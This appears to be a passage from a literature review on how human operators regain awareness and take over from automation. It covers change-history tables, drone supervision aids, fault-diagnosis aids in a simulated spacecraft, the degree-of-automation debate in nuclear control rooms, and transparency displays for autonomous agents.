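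Participants watched about fifty slow-moving aircraft and reported significant changes. Each 15-minute scenario had about 36. About half were aircraft coming within 75, 50 or 25 miles of the participant's ship, which are fairly easy to infer from the map. The others included new arrivals, turns towards the ship and sudden drops in altitude. To report a change, participants selected the aircraft and then the attribute that had changed. Five times in each scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while participants rated their workload. The aircraft kept moving during these interruptions.

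Each participant used one of five displays. The first was the map alone. The second added a button that replayed everything since the start of the last interruption at twenty times normal speed. The third also marked each changed aircraft in the replay with a red triangle and a popping sound. The fourth put these markers on the live map, with no replay, and the fifth was CHEX. The table below combines figures from St. John and colleagues with detection rates that Smallman and St. John report for the same experiment. The times exclude the interruption itself.

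| Display | Time to report a change that happened in view | Time to report a change from an interruption | Changes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map alone | 17 s | 23 s | 60% |
| Plain replay | 22 s | 32 s | 60% |
| CHEX | 1 s | 10 s | 100% |

The ten seconds for CHEX probably reflect a queue, since participants came back to several changes and could report only one at a time.

Plain replay did badly partly because it relied on people's ability to spot changes, which had already proved unreliable, and showed them dozens of symbols moving at twenty times normal speed. The map did not show altitude, so the replay could not reveal changes in it. Replaying two minutes of missed events took only six seconds, but the live situation moved on meanwhile, which in effect lengthened the interruption. Participants used the replay more than thirty times per scenario, although there were only five interruptions.

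Marking the changes in the replay raised detection to nearly 80%, but the markers disappeared when the replay ended. People who had markers on the live map missed few changes but made more errors than any other group. They could see which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how. Operators need both pieces of information, and only the table showed them together.

Participants used replay about as often in the last scenario as in the first. St. John and colleagues call this naive realism, a misplaced faith in displays that look realistic. An operator's liking for a recovery aid is therefore poor evidence that it works. The same applies to drivers who felt well informed by detailed takeover requests.

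St. John and colleagues describe plain replay as worse than no tool at all. People with replay were slower than people with the map alone, at least when easy and hard changes were analysed separately, but they reported just as many changes. Only about seven people used each display. More importantly, the CHEX table listed exactly the changes that participants were meant to report, so their task was close to copying rows from one part of the screen to another. The perfect score shows how useful a flawless detector is to someone whose only job is to report what it finds, but real detectors make mistakes and real operators have other things to do.

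### When the operator has other work

In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) tested a version of CHEX in a job with more tasks. Each of their 51 students played a frigate coordinator who had to classify aircraft as hostile, uncertain or harmless, judge how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and fire missiles at them. The students also had to notice when an aircraft they had already classified turned hostile. About half of the students had the table.

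Those with the table missed 14.9% of these critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the group with the table let more hostile aircraft hit the ship and rated their mental load higher, at 7.2 out of 10 compared with 6.3. They also more often looked at a change without noticing it. They spent only 2.4% of the time looking at the table, so the time lost to looking at it doesn't seem to fully explain these problems. Vallières and colleagues suggest that deciding when to check the table was itself a burden.

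In a second experiment, 39 other students used the same simulation but only had to report aircraft that turned hostile. This time, students with the table missed fewer changes, found them faster and reported a lower mental load than those without it. They spent 11.5% of the time looking at the table.

The contrast suggests that people need spare attention to benefit from a record. But this table was harder to use than the one from 2005. It listed every change, although 25 of the 33 in each scenario were unimportant, and it made no sound when a new row appeared. The clutter alone cannot explain the failure, because the same table helped the students who had nothing else to do. Still, a shorter list might have helped the busy students too.

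The measure of missed changes in the first experiment may also have hidden some benefit of the table. The researchers counted a change as detected if the student did anything with the aircraft within 15 seconds, and a busy student might have clicked on it for another reason. This does not explain the extra hits on the ship, which are the stronger evidence against the table.

Unlike these two experiments, a study by Hodgetts and colleagues made people catch up after an absence. It used the same simulation, and in half of the scenarios the display vanished for 24 seconds while participants answered questions about the mission. Of the 62 students, 20 had a table of changes, 21 had a timeline of when each aircraft would reach the ship, and 21 had neither.

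After the interruption, students without an aid made their first action in 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 2.6 seconds with the table and 3.0 seconds with the timeline. They made decisions more slowly for about 20 seconds and then returned to their earlier speed, while the other two groups took somewhat longer to recover. Students with the table reported more mental load and time pressure, although they looked at it for only 5% of the first 40 seconds after returning. Students without an aid moved their gaze between parts of the screen more often, which may have helped them take in the whole situation.

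A half-second delay matters little if the table contains something the operator needs to know, but in this experiment it contained almost nothing of the kind. Hodgetts and colleagues made sure that no aircraft turned hostile during the interruption or in the 20 seconds before and after it, so that they could isolate the effect of breaking people's concentration. The table therefore slowed the students without giving them a chance to recover a critical change. The experiment is good evidence that a record slows people down, but it provides little evidence on whether the delay is worthwhile after an eventful absence.

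### Recovery aids for supervisors of drones

In experiments with drone supervisors, important events did happen while the operator was away. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006), students supervised four simulated drones that flew largely by themselves. Six times in 35 minutes, the students went to another room and spent about two minutes finding places on an online map. When they came back, they faced a problem with either one possible solution or several.

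In one of the harder problems, a dangerous area had appeared on a drone's route, and the student had to send the drone around it. The map showed where the area was, but only the history showed that it had been moving south while the student was away, which made the northern route the better choice.

One group of students had a timeline with an icon for each event, and could select an icon to see the map as it was at that moment. A second group could also play back any stretch of time at about ten times normal speed. A third group had only the message log in the ordinary display. Students with either aid detected about 90% of the events, while those with only the log detected 75%. For the harder problems, recovery tended to be quickest with the icons alone, probably because students could jump straight to an event without watching everything in between.

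These results are only hints, since the study tested nine students and found that the aids had no reliable effect on recovery time. Scott and colleagues call the improvement in simple decisions significant, but their p-value of 0.102 is above even their lenient threshold of 0.1. The aids made no clear difference to accuracy on the harder decisions, where history should matter most.

Later studies tested aids for a mission commander who oversees a team of drone operators. Wan, Scott and Cummings (2007), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations*, gave the commander a timeline of mission changes. It slowed recovery but improved decisions, especially in complex situations. As with takeovers in a car, the delay may be acceptable if the situation allows the extra seconds. Participants with military experience benefited less than the others, perhaps because they already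 knew where to look. Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014), in *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, found that an aid made recovery faster and more accurate.

### What to list, in what order and how far back

A designer's most important choice is which changes to record. If the table lists everything, the operator has to find the few rows that matter, and a failing system can produce a flood of messages just when she has the least time to read them. In the experiment by Scott and colleagues, several students found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the icons for threats and targets, and used those for the drones' own status only when the experimenters asked them to report what had happened. Scott and colleagues recommend recording events relevant to the operator's goals and the actions she can take.

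A strict filter has a different drawback, because the operator may assume that a short list is complete. If the designer did not foresee that a slow drift in pressure could matter, no detector will log it. St. John and Smallman accept that significant changes are hard to define, but think that even simple rules are much better than unaided searching. They would use the rules to draw attention to an event and leave its interpretation to the operator.

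Listing changes in time order preserves the sequence an operator needs to work out what led to what, but it can put a critical change below a dozen trivial ones. People found the most significant changes faster with a CHEX table sorted by importance than with the alternative displays. But the software must then rank the changes by importance, and an error can put the crucial row at the bottom. Letting the operator re-sort the table avoids committing to one order, but re-sorting takes time.

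The replay in the 2005 experiment started at the beginning of the last interruption, which kept it short but left out anything the operator had missed before she left. This matters because people with the map alone missed 30% of changes even while they were watching, compared with 48% of those that happened during interruptions. A record of the whole session includes these earlier changes, but the operator has to scroll through it.

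St. John and Smallman studied a simulated mission in which people followed messages from team members. Showing new messages directly on the map, and older ones only on request, worked better than hiding all the messages or showing them all. They suggest that some clutter on the map is acceptable just after an interruption, when catching up is the main task, but not during ordinary monitoring.

### From interruptions to handovers

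Most of these experiments interrupted people who were monitoring a display and then let them resume. They did not test what happens when a person takes back a job that a machine has been doing. In the air-defence tasks, no automation was defending the ship while the screen was blank. The drone experiments come closer to this situation, because the drones kept flying while their supervisor was away.

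A handover makes a record more necessary and harder to design. The operator has to know what the automation did as well as what happened around it. If a controller has kept a reactor's temperature level by using all the available cooling, a list of temperature changes will be empty, and only a record of the controller's actions will show that no cooling is left. It is also harder to decide where the record should start, because a person watching a machine that works well may gradually stop following what it does without anyone noticing when, whereas an interruption starts when the screen goes blank. Logs of an AI agent's actions have the same problems over much longer runs.

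Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects that one person on shore will watch several ships during long ocean crossings. If a ship suddenly needs help after weeks of trouble-free sailing, that person may know almost nothing about its situation. Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, proposes a "quickly getting into the loop" display to help with this problem.

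In Porathe's concept paper *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, the display would appear automatically during an alarm and give the operator simple information when she needs it. A copy of the ship's AI system would also run on shore, so that she could keep following the situation if the connection failed briefly. Until the connection returned, the copy could only estimate what the ship was doing.

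Porathe describes the 2022 paper as work in process that presents early concepts, and there seems to be no published test of the display. A test would need to be demanding. Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had people monitor one or three simulated ships for 5 or 30 minutes, then gave them 20 or 60 seconds to step in. Hodgetts and colleagues' students needed about 20 seconds to get back to their normal speed after a 24-second absence, even though they had been doing the task themselves until the screen went blank.

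## Diagnoses, recommended actions and automatic repairs

An operator who has only a record of changes must work out for herself what has gone wrong. A diagnosis aid names the probable cause of a fault, and some aids also recommend a repair or carry it out. This saves her time while the aid works. But if the aid stops working or names the wrong cause, she has to diagnose the fault herself after a long period of not needing to. To find out whether people can do this, researchers have mostly tested students looking after a simulated spacecraft. Experiments with professionals are rarer, and they have led to a dispute about whether the students' results apply to real control rooms.

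### One fault and three kinds of help

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a remote space capsule. Its five subsystems regulate oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and run automatically until a fault occurs. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes two experiments that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran with AutoCAMS. In their version, nine faults could occur in the supply of oxygen or of nitrogen, which sets the cabin pressure. The faults included blocked valves, leaking valves and defective sensors.

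Suppose a blockage in a valve cuts off the oxygen. A red alarm comes on and a clock starts to count the seconds. The alarm doesn't name the fault, so the operator has to look for it. The screen hides the tank levels, valve flows and history graphs, and shows each one for only ten seconds when she clicks on it. A low oxygen reading might mean that too little oxygen is getting through, or that the sensor is wrong. If the flow reading is also low, the sensor is probably fine. She can identify most faults from two to four such readings. For the hardest ones, she also has to intervene and watch the effect.

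She then picks a repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and until it is done she has to control the oxygen by hand. If she ordered the right repair, the alarm turns green and the automatic control resumes. Otherwise, the alarm stays red and she has to keep the oxygen steady while she thinks again. Her two smaller jobs are to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and to click on an icon whenever it appears.

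The diagnosis aid, AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent), adds a message to the alarm. The experimenters used three versions of it:

- *Diagnosis only*: AFIRA names the fault. The operator has to remember what to do about it and then do it.
- *Diagnosis and advice*: AFIRA also lists the necessary actions, and the operator carries them out.
- *Automatic repair*: AFIRA shows the diagnosis and the list, and carries out every step itself once the operator confirms.

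All three versions give the same diagnosis, and with each of them the operator can check the readings before she acts on it.

### When the aid stops

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for a day and passed a test on the procedures. On the second day they worked in four groups of 14. Three groups each had a different version of AFIRA, and the fourth had no aid. Everyone worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. The three AFIRA groups had the aid only in the middle three blocks, and worked unaided in the first and last.

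The aid helped a great deal while it was available and correct. In the first block, without the aid, the groups correctly diagnosed between 81% and 87% of the faults at the first attempt. This rose to about 100% with AFIRA, compared with 91% for the group that continued without it. The table shows how the three versions differed.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and advice | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|
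| Time from alarm to correct repair order, with aid | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range during faults, with aid | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Diagnosis by hand, last block compared with first | As accurate, faster | As accurate, faster | As accurate, faster |
| Stabilising by hand, last block compared with first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

As expected, oxygen stayed in range longest with automatic repair, since only that version controlled the oxygen for the operator. The faster repair orders are harder to explain, because all three groups received the same diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues think that students with automatic repair accepted the diagnosis sooner and checked it less. These students spent less time checking than the group with only the diagnosis, and with the hardest faults they tended to skip the interventions that would have shown whether the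 diagnosis was right. Part of the difference in speed may have a simpler cause, since confirming a plan is probably quicker than finding the right order in a menu.

When the aid was gone, all three groups diagnosed as accurately as in the first block and faster, probably because they had had more practice. Two hours of ready-made diagnoses had apparently not stopped them from learning how the system behaved. It may have helped that the experimenters had warned them that AFIRA could be wrong and told them to check it. They opened more than 90% of the readings they needed for a proper check. Checking a diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one, so these students kept practising in a way that an operator who simply accepts the diagnoses would not.

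By contrast, the two groups that had continued to stabilise the system by hand were clearly better at it in the last block than in the first, while the group with automatic repair was slightly worse. The experimenters call this evidence weak because they had to pool those two groups to test the difference and had lost four students' data to a technical problem. They also point out that loss of skill takes months or years in real work, so an experiment of a few hours may underestimate it.

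The students were also still learning, so those with automatic repair had hardly any skill to lose and mainly missed two hours of practice that the others got. Missing practice is a problem for training new operators, but we can infer little from the result about how quickly experienced operators get worse. The result does fit Endsley and Kaber's finding about automated implementation.

### When the aid is wrong

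In the fourth block, the experimenters tested a failure that is less obvious to the operator than losing the aid altogether. AFIRA diagnosed six faults correctly, then gave its first wrong diagnosis on the seventh.

Many students followed the wrong diagnosis, including six of the 14 who received only a diagnosis (42.9%), seven of the 14 who also received advice (50%) and five of the 14 with automatic repair (35.7%). With groups this small, the differences between the versions could easily be due to chance. Of the 14 students who had never had an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. For this fault, the aided students would have done much better with only an alarm. Reducing the degree of automation did not protect them, which makes sense because even the least automated version gave the wrong diagnosis.

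Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it, and those readings plainly contradicted it. The other seven had left out part of the check.

The computer logged how long students spent on each reading. Those who caught the error spent longer than they had with earlier faults, as people do when something doesn't fit. Those who missed it clicked through the readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues concluded that these students had looked at the data without taking it in.

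The log could not rule out that these students had noticed the contradiction and decided that the aid was right anyway. The second experiment, in which 88 students used AFIRA with automatic repair, tested this possibility. The simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and the student then had to state which readings they had opened and what these had shown.

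Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened everything they needed to check it. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if AFIRA had been right, but it was much lower. Only one student knew about all the contradictory readings and followed AFIRA anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked.

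This supports the idea that people can check without taking anything in, but the evidence comes from only four students. The questions also came after the decision, so a student may have briefly registered the low flow and then remembered it as normal because that fitted the diagnosis. The difference matters less in a control room than in psychology, because the operator orders the wrong repair either way. To make sure operators check a diagnosis, a company might require them to open certain displays before accepting it, and log whether they did, but 11 of the 18 students who were wrong in the first experiment would have met that requirement.

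### What one failure teaches

The second experiment also tested whether experience with the aid makes people more careful. Half of the students saw AFIRA give a wrong diagnosis for the first fault, and the other half saw no wrong diagnosis until the end. Before the final wrong diagnosis, they had received either five or 20 correct ones in a row. The table shows how many students in each group of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

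| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure made the error, compared with two of the 44 who had. Adding 15 more correct diagnoses in between made no reliable difference, at least within one session, although the experimenters had expected a long run of them to make people careless.

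Students' ratings of their trust in AFIRA dropped sharply after an early failure. Their trust recovered slowly as the aid went on to be right, but it never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. Students who had seen the early failure also checked more, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, against 92.0% for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust returned. It seems that people can regain trust in an aid and still keep the habit of checking it.

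Manzey and colleagues therefore suggest letting operators experience a failure of the aid during training. This seems sensible, since it is easy to do and the effect was large. But the session lasted two hours at most, and an operator may work for years with an aid that is never wrong. The experiment doesn't show how often she would need a reminder.

Trust may still affect how quickly people respond. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, used a simulation of air traffic control in which automation detected and resolved most conflicts between aircraft. Participants had to step in when it missed one, and they periodically rated their trust, fatigue and workload. Those with average or high trust in general took longer to respond to a missed conflict after trusting the automation more than they usually did. People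 with low trust showed no such effect.

Workload did not predict how well participants took over. Fatigue did, but unexpectedly, people who were generally less tired than the others responded faster when they felt more tired than usual. Griffiths and colleagues hope that future systems could use such ratings to recognise when an operator is in a bad state to take over, and give her back some of the work before anything fails. Because the results are so mixed, such a system seems some way off. The finding about trust is still useful because it compares each person with themselves, so it cannot simply mean that trusting people are slower in general.

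### When operators use the time to study the fault

An earlier experiment with essentially the same spacecraft simulation had different results. *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) also compared three levels of help. At the lowest level, operators had a computerised guide for finding faults. At the middle level, they received a diagnosis and advice on how to recover from the fault. At the highest, the aid diagnosed the fault and carried out the recovery itself unless the operator vetoed it. The aid failed completely in a tenth of the trials.

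Lorenz and colleagues had expected operators with the most automation to be most affected by these failures. Instead, the time operators needed to identify a fault rose more with diagnosis and advice than with automatic recovery. Records of which information operators looked at suggested that those with automatic recovery used the time it freed to examine the fault. The researchers concluded that more automation can improve people's understanding of a fault, as long as the display makes the relevant information easy to look up.

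In Berlin, automatic repair reduced students' workload just as much, but those students checked less than others, so spare time is evidently not enough to make people check. The students seem to have spent some of that time on their other duties, since they immediately became better at logging the carbon dioxide level on time, while the other aided groups improved more slowly.

The most convincing explanation for the difference, which Manzey and colleagues point out, is a detail of the aid's design. Both experiments used automatic repair with human approval, but the approval worked differently. In the 2002 experiment, the most automated aid waited for a fixed time before it sent the repair order, so that the operator could veto it. She could not shorten the wait, so she had little reason not to spend it studying the fault. In Berlin, the aid waited for the operator to confirm the repair.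 Every reading she checked first delayed it, which gave her a reason to hurry.

Other differences may have contributed. The aid failed regularly in the 2002 experiment, and the second Berlin experiment showed that a single failure does a lot to keep people checking. But this would apply to operators at every level, so it doesn't explain why those with advice were worse off than those with automatic recovery. The older experiment also had strong practice effects, which Manzey and colleagues think make its results hard to interpret.

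The kind of failure also differed. In 2002, the aid failed on occasional trials scattered among ones where it worked, whereas in Berlin the students did a whole block without it. Someone waiting for advice that doesn't come may lose time before she starts looking for the fault herself, and this delay would count as slow diagnosis even if her skills were intact.

The results of the two experiments may also conflict on fewer points than they seem to. Manzey and colleagues say the effects they found on the return to manual work resemble those found by Lorenz and colleagues. If manual work here means controlling the system by hand, the results conflict only on diagnosis.

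An experiment could settle most of this by giving everyone the same aid, then letting half of them confirm the repair and making the other half wait out a fixed pause. Neither team made this comparison. If the pause proved to be what mattered, designers would still have to weigh it against the delay to every repair, including urgent ones, and the risk that a distracted operator would fail to veto a wrong one. An aid that waits for confirmation would do nothing if the operator was distracted.

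Designers can also try to make operators think by giving them more information. *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Safety-Critical Systems* (Montano, 2011) deals with aircraft whose computers rearrange themselves after a fault, for example by switching off minor services so that essential ones can continue. Most research in this area aimed to do this automatically, with the pilot noticing as little as possible. Montano's system instead proposed possible rearrangements to the pilot, giving the justification for each, its consequences and the uncertainty in the sensor data. The idea was that pilots decide by imagining what would happen, and need this kind of information to do it.

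In seven experiments with 13 airline pilots and other civilian pilots, the system improved their decisions and situation awareness, and it reduced their workload when time was very short. The group was small, and Montano was testing his own design. None of the experiments tested how the pilots managed after the system was taken away, so they show that reasons can help pilots choose, but not that pilots learn anything lasting from them.

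### Do the most automated systems fail worst?

The more general claim behind these experiments is that a higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance and make work easier while the automation functions, but make performance worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

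Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and others of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured very different things, from the speed of diagnosis to the accuracy of military decisions, so the researchers converted the results into ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Two versions got different ranks for performance only if the difference between them was statistically significant.

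More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance when people had to take over. The average correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, were 0.51 and −0.34. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased. The loss at takeover was much larger in a small set of experiments in which the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. On this evidence, designers should worry far more about an aid that recommends what to do than about one that only names the fault.

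The Berlin experiment belongs to that small set, but it fits this conclusion badly. Students who had received advice took over no worse than those who had received only a diagnosis. Problems appeared only with the version that carried out the repair. Ranks also hide the size of an effect, so the slight decline in stabilising the oxygen, which the experimenters called weak, counted as much as a collapse would have. Only nine of the 18 experiments had data on how people performed after taking over.

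Jamieson and Skraaning object mainly to the participants. In 14 of the 18 experiments, they were students, many of whom had learned the task within hours. The other four studies tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise, military personnel on a futuristic task, air traffic controllers, and, in Sarter and Schroeder's study, airline pilots in icing conditions. Together, these four show hardly any of the predicted effects. In one of them, participants even performed worse with more automation while it was working.

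This is a fair reason for caution about applying the results to a power station, but it is weaker evidence that the effect doesn't exist. Only one of the four studies, the one with air traffic controllers, contributed a figure for manual performance after a failure. That figure was zero, meaning that the degree of automation made no reliable difference, but a single study with professionals is weak evidence against the others.

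### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

To get better evidence, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures on the system that relieves pressure in the plant. The researchers compared doing everything by hand with three degrees of computer help in following the steps. At some point, a valve failed to close.

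The crews handled this failure about equally well at every level of automation, and their workload did not differ either. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues, who had an interest in defending their own meta-analysis, replied with five objections. The most serious is that the valve that failed was part of the plant, while the computerised procedures kept working throughout. When an aid designed to help with faults keeps working, one would expect people who get more help from it to handle a fault at least as well as others. A test of the lumberjack effect would have needed the procedures to disappear or suggest a wrong step.

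This objection seems right, and an earlier article by Jamieson and Skraaning unintentionally supports it. In that article they previewed what appears to be the same experiment, and they listed the crews' performance as routine performance, not as performance after a failure. The crews were in the same position as students in the Berlin experiments who faced a blocked valve while AFIRA was working correctly.

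Another objection is that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment, not whether they knew what the readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues suspect that the test partly measured general knowledge of the plant. That would explain why awareness did not fall with automation, but it is harder to see why it rose, since the crews presumably knew the plant equally well whichever version they were using.

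The critics also found it odd to dismiss what the operators said. As predicted, crews rated themselves further out of the loop when they had more automation. Such impressions can mislead, as they did with takeover requests. Still, if operators with years of experience feel they are losing track of a process, a designer should want to know why.

The experiment did not measure routine performance, so there was nothing to compare with performance after the failure. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real difference, which is a good reason not to conclude much from the lack of effects on workload and valve handling. The small sample cannot explain the improvement in awareness, which was large enough to detect even with so few crews.

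In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections and did not change their minds. A later experiment contradicted them on awareness. *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared emergency procedures for a nuclear plant on paper, in electronic form and in a more automated computer-based form. With the most automated form, operators performed well and had less mental work, but were less aware of the situation. The lumberjack effect predicts this for the time before a failure. The experiment does not show what operators would do if the computer stopped in the middle of an emergency.

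The two sides have therefore mostly studied different events. In the experiments with students, the aid became unavailable or was wrong, and the student had to do its work. In the nuclear simulator, the crew had to deal with a fault while the aid kept working. The participants also differ, in ways that could favor either group. Licensed operators know far more about their plant than students know about a space capsule after a day of training, and they work in crews, where a colleague may catch a mistake. But operators have also had years, rather than the students' two hours, to get used to automation that is almost always right.

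Experiments that vary only one of these things at a time would help more than further argument. To separate the effect of the participants from that of the task, the US nuclear regulator (NRC) ran three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks, then checked the results by testing formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. The same approach would work for testing a diagnosis aid that fails. Until someone tries it, nobody knows whether experienced crews would have caught the wrong diagnosis that up to half of the students followed.

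Despite these doubts, Johnson (2025), writing about human-centred industry, still describes the trade-off as clear and cites the meta-analysis for it. For anyone designing an aid now, the experiments with students support Bainbridge's advice on regular hands-on practice, even if the wider theory turns out to be wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning think the debate is too narrow, because researchers who ask only how much the machine should do neglect other choices that designers have to make. A highly automated plant might have many automatic systems that each send their own messages, or one system that sends messages for all of them. One operator might deal with the automation alone, or the whole crew might follow the exchange. Designers also decide how much of the automation's activity the crew can see, which *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* examines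 in three experiments with licensed crews.

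## Displays that show what the automation is doing and why

Designers can show the operator what the automation is doing, and why, for as long as it runs. A takeover request, a list of changes or a diagnosis usually reaches her when she already has something to catch up on. If she has been following a continuous display, she should have less to work out when she takes over. This depends on her looking at it while nothing is wrong, which people do badly. Experiments suggest that such displays can help people understand an automated system and judge its suggestions. But few of these experiments required anyone to take back control, so most of the evidence is only indirectly relevant to handovers.

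### Two opposite meanings of "transparent"

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, distinguish two nearly opposite uses of the word "transparent". In human factors, automation is transparent if the operator can see into it and observe its goals, activities and limits. In fields such as the remote control of machines, it is transparent if she can see through it, because it works so smoothly that she seems to be acting directly on the task.

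A designer told to make a system more transparent might add a display or take one away, because the word has two meanings. In research on how operators supervise automation, it nearly always means being able to see into the automation. Skraaning and colleagues would like to call this "apparency", a word from a 1978 report on remote-controlled undersea machines, but they mostly use "transparency" themselves.

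Hiding automation is sometimes the right choice. Electronic stability control silently corrects a car's loss of grip, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show the driver how. The driver could hardly use the information in the time available. But hiding automation works only if the operator will never have to step in, and designers can be wrong about that. Boeing was wrong about it with the 737 MAX, whose pilots could not see that software was pushing the nose down.

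Skraaning and colleagues found no guidance on when to use each approach. They also describe a middle course, "translucent" automation, which gives the operator a simplified account of how it works when she needs one. They know of no worked-out method for designing it. At a minimum, an operator who may have to take over a function needs to know that the function exists and whether it is active.

### Action, reasons and expectations

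*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the model that has dominated research on what these displays should show. Chen and colleagues developed the model, known as SAT, at the US Army Research Laboratory for use with agents, meaning robots or programs that pursue goals with some independence. It turns Endsley's three levels of situation awareness into three levels of information that an agent has to supply.

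The group later tested the model on a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a 2018 review of the group's experiments, describes the display. The table shows how the display's contents correspond to the model.

| Level | What the operator should learn | What the robot's display shows |
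|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing and trying to achieve | Location, goal, remaining resources, objects it has detected, and its estimate of what the soldiers are doing |
| 2 | Why it is doing this | The main motive for its current action, such as saving time |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how certain that is | Predicted arrival time and use of resources, with haloes around uncertain objects |

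Suppose the robot leaves the direct route to the meeting point. The first level shows a soldier that it has detected an obstacle and is still heading for the meeting point. The second level shows that it chose this detour to save time. She may know something the robot doesn't, such as that the squad will be late anyway and will need the robot's battery afterwards. The third level shows that the detour will leave the battery nearly empty, so she can step in before that happens. A halo around the obstacle's icon means the obstacle may not be there.

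Showing an agent's reasons is useful because its plan can make sense given its priorities even when one of those priorities no longer matters. The review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) points out that without the reasons, the operator may not realise that the plan is worse than it could be.

The levels in the SAT model do not build on each other as Endsley's do. Chen and colleagues think that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasoning in between. This fits the finding that drivers who learned the reason for a takeover request did not notice more of the scene. Chen and colleagues also stress that transparency should not always increase trust, because people ought to trust an agent less if a display reveals that it is unreliable.

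Reasons can be hard to show briefly. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell that uses icons to help an operator choose among several unmanned vehicles. A larger icon means the vehicle can reach the target sooner, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. If the agent picks a more distant vehicle, the operator can see at a glance that the nearest one lacks the right equipment.

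In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues at NASA tested a planner that recommends diversion airports for airliners. In their example, a passenger falls seriously ill and the planner ranks Cheyenne above Denver, although Denver is closer. The display lists the factors behind the ranking and the numerical weight of each. It shows that Cheyenne's airport is three nautical miles from a trauma centre and that Denver's is further from one. An operator who cares more about landing soon can change the weights and run the planner again.

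Four flight dispatchers and two pilots tried the planner with and without these features. All six preferred having them. They also felt more confident that they had chosen suitable airports, at 7.83 on a nine-point scale with the features and 6.33 without. Brandt and colleagues report only ratings in this paper, and nobody had to find an airport after the planner failed.

### What happened when people used such displays

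The best support for the SAT model comes from a 2016 experiment by Mercado and others. College students supervised a team of unmanned vehicles defending a base. An agent suggested which vehicles to send and by which routes, and the students chose which plan to use. They saw the basic plan, the plan with reasons, or the plan with reasons and predictions, including how uncertain the predictions were.

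Students made the best decisions with the fullest display. They were better at accepting the agent's correct suggestions and rejecting its wrong ones, took no longer to decide, and did not report more mental work. The improvement in rejecting wrong suggestions is especially encouraging after the results with AFIRA.

Stowers and others repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Students again performed best with the most information, but this time they responded more slowly. The extra reading time might not matter to someone planning a mission, but it would to a driver. The students were choosing plans throughout both experiments, so neither measured how people take back control.

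In the test of the supply robot's display, participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot, and each used four versions of the display. They answered questions about the robot like those asked during Kaber and Endsley's freezes. When the display included predictions as well as reasons, participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its actions better. They also trusted the robot more and reported no extra workload. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit.

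These improvements were small, with differences between the displays accounting for about 6 or 7% of the variation in people's answers. People understood the robot's reasoning better after the display added predictions, which is odd because the second level of the model is the one meant to help with that. Perhaps a motive such as "save time" means little to people until they see what it leads to. The experiment measured awareness, trust and workload while the robot was working, and no one took over from it.

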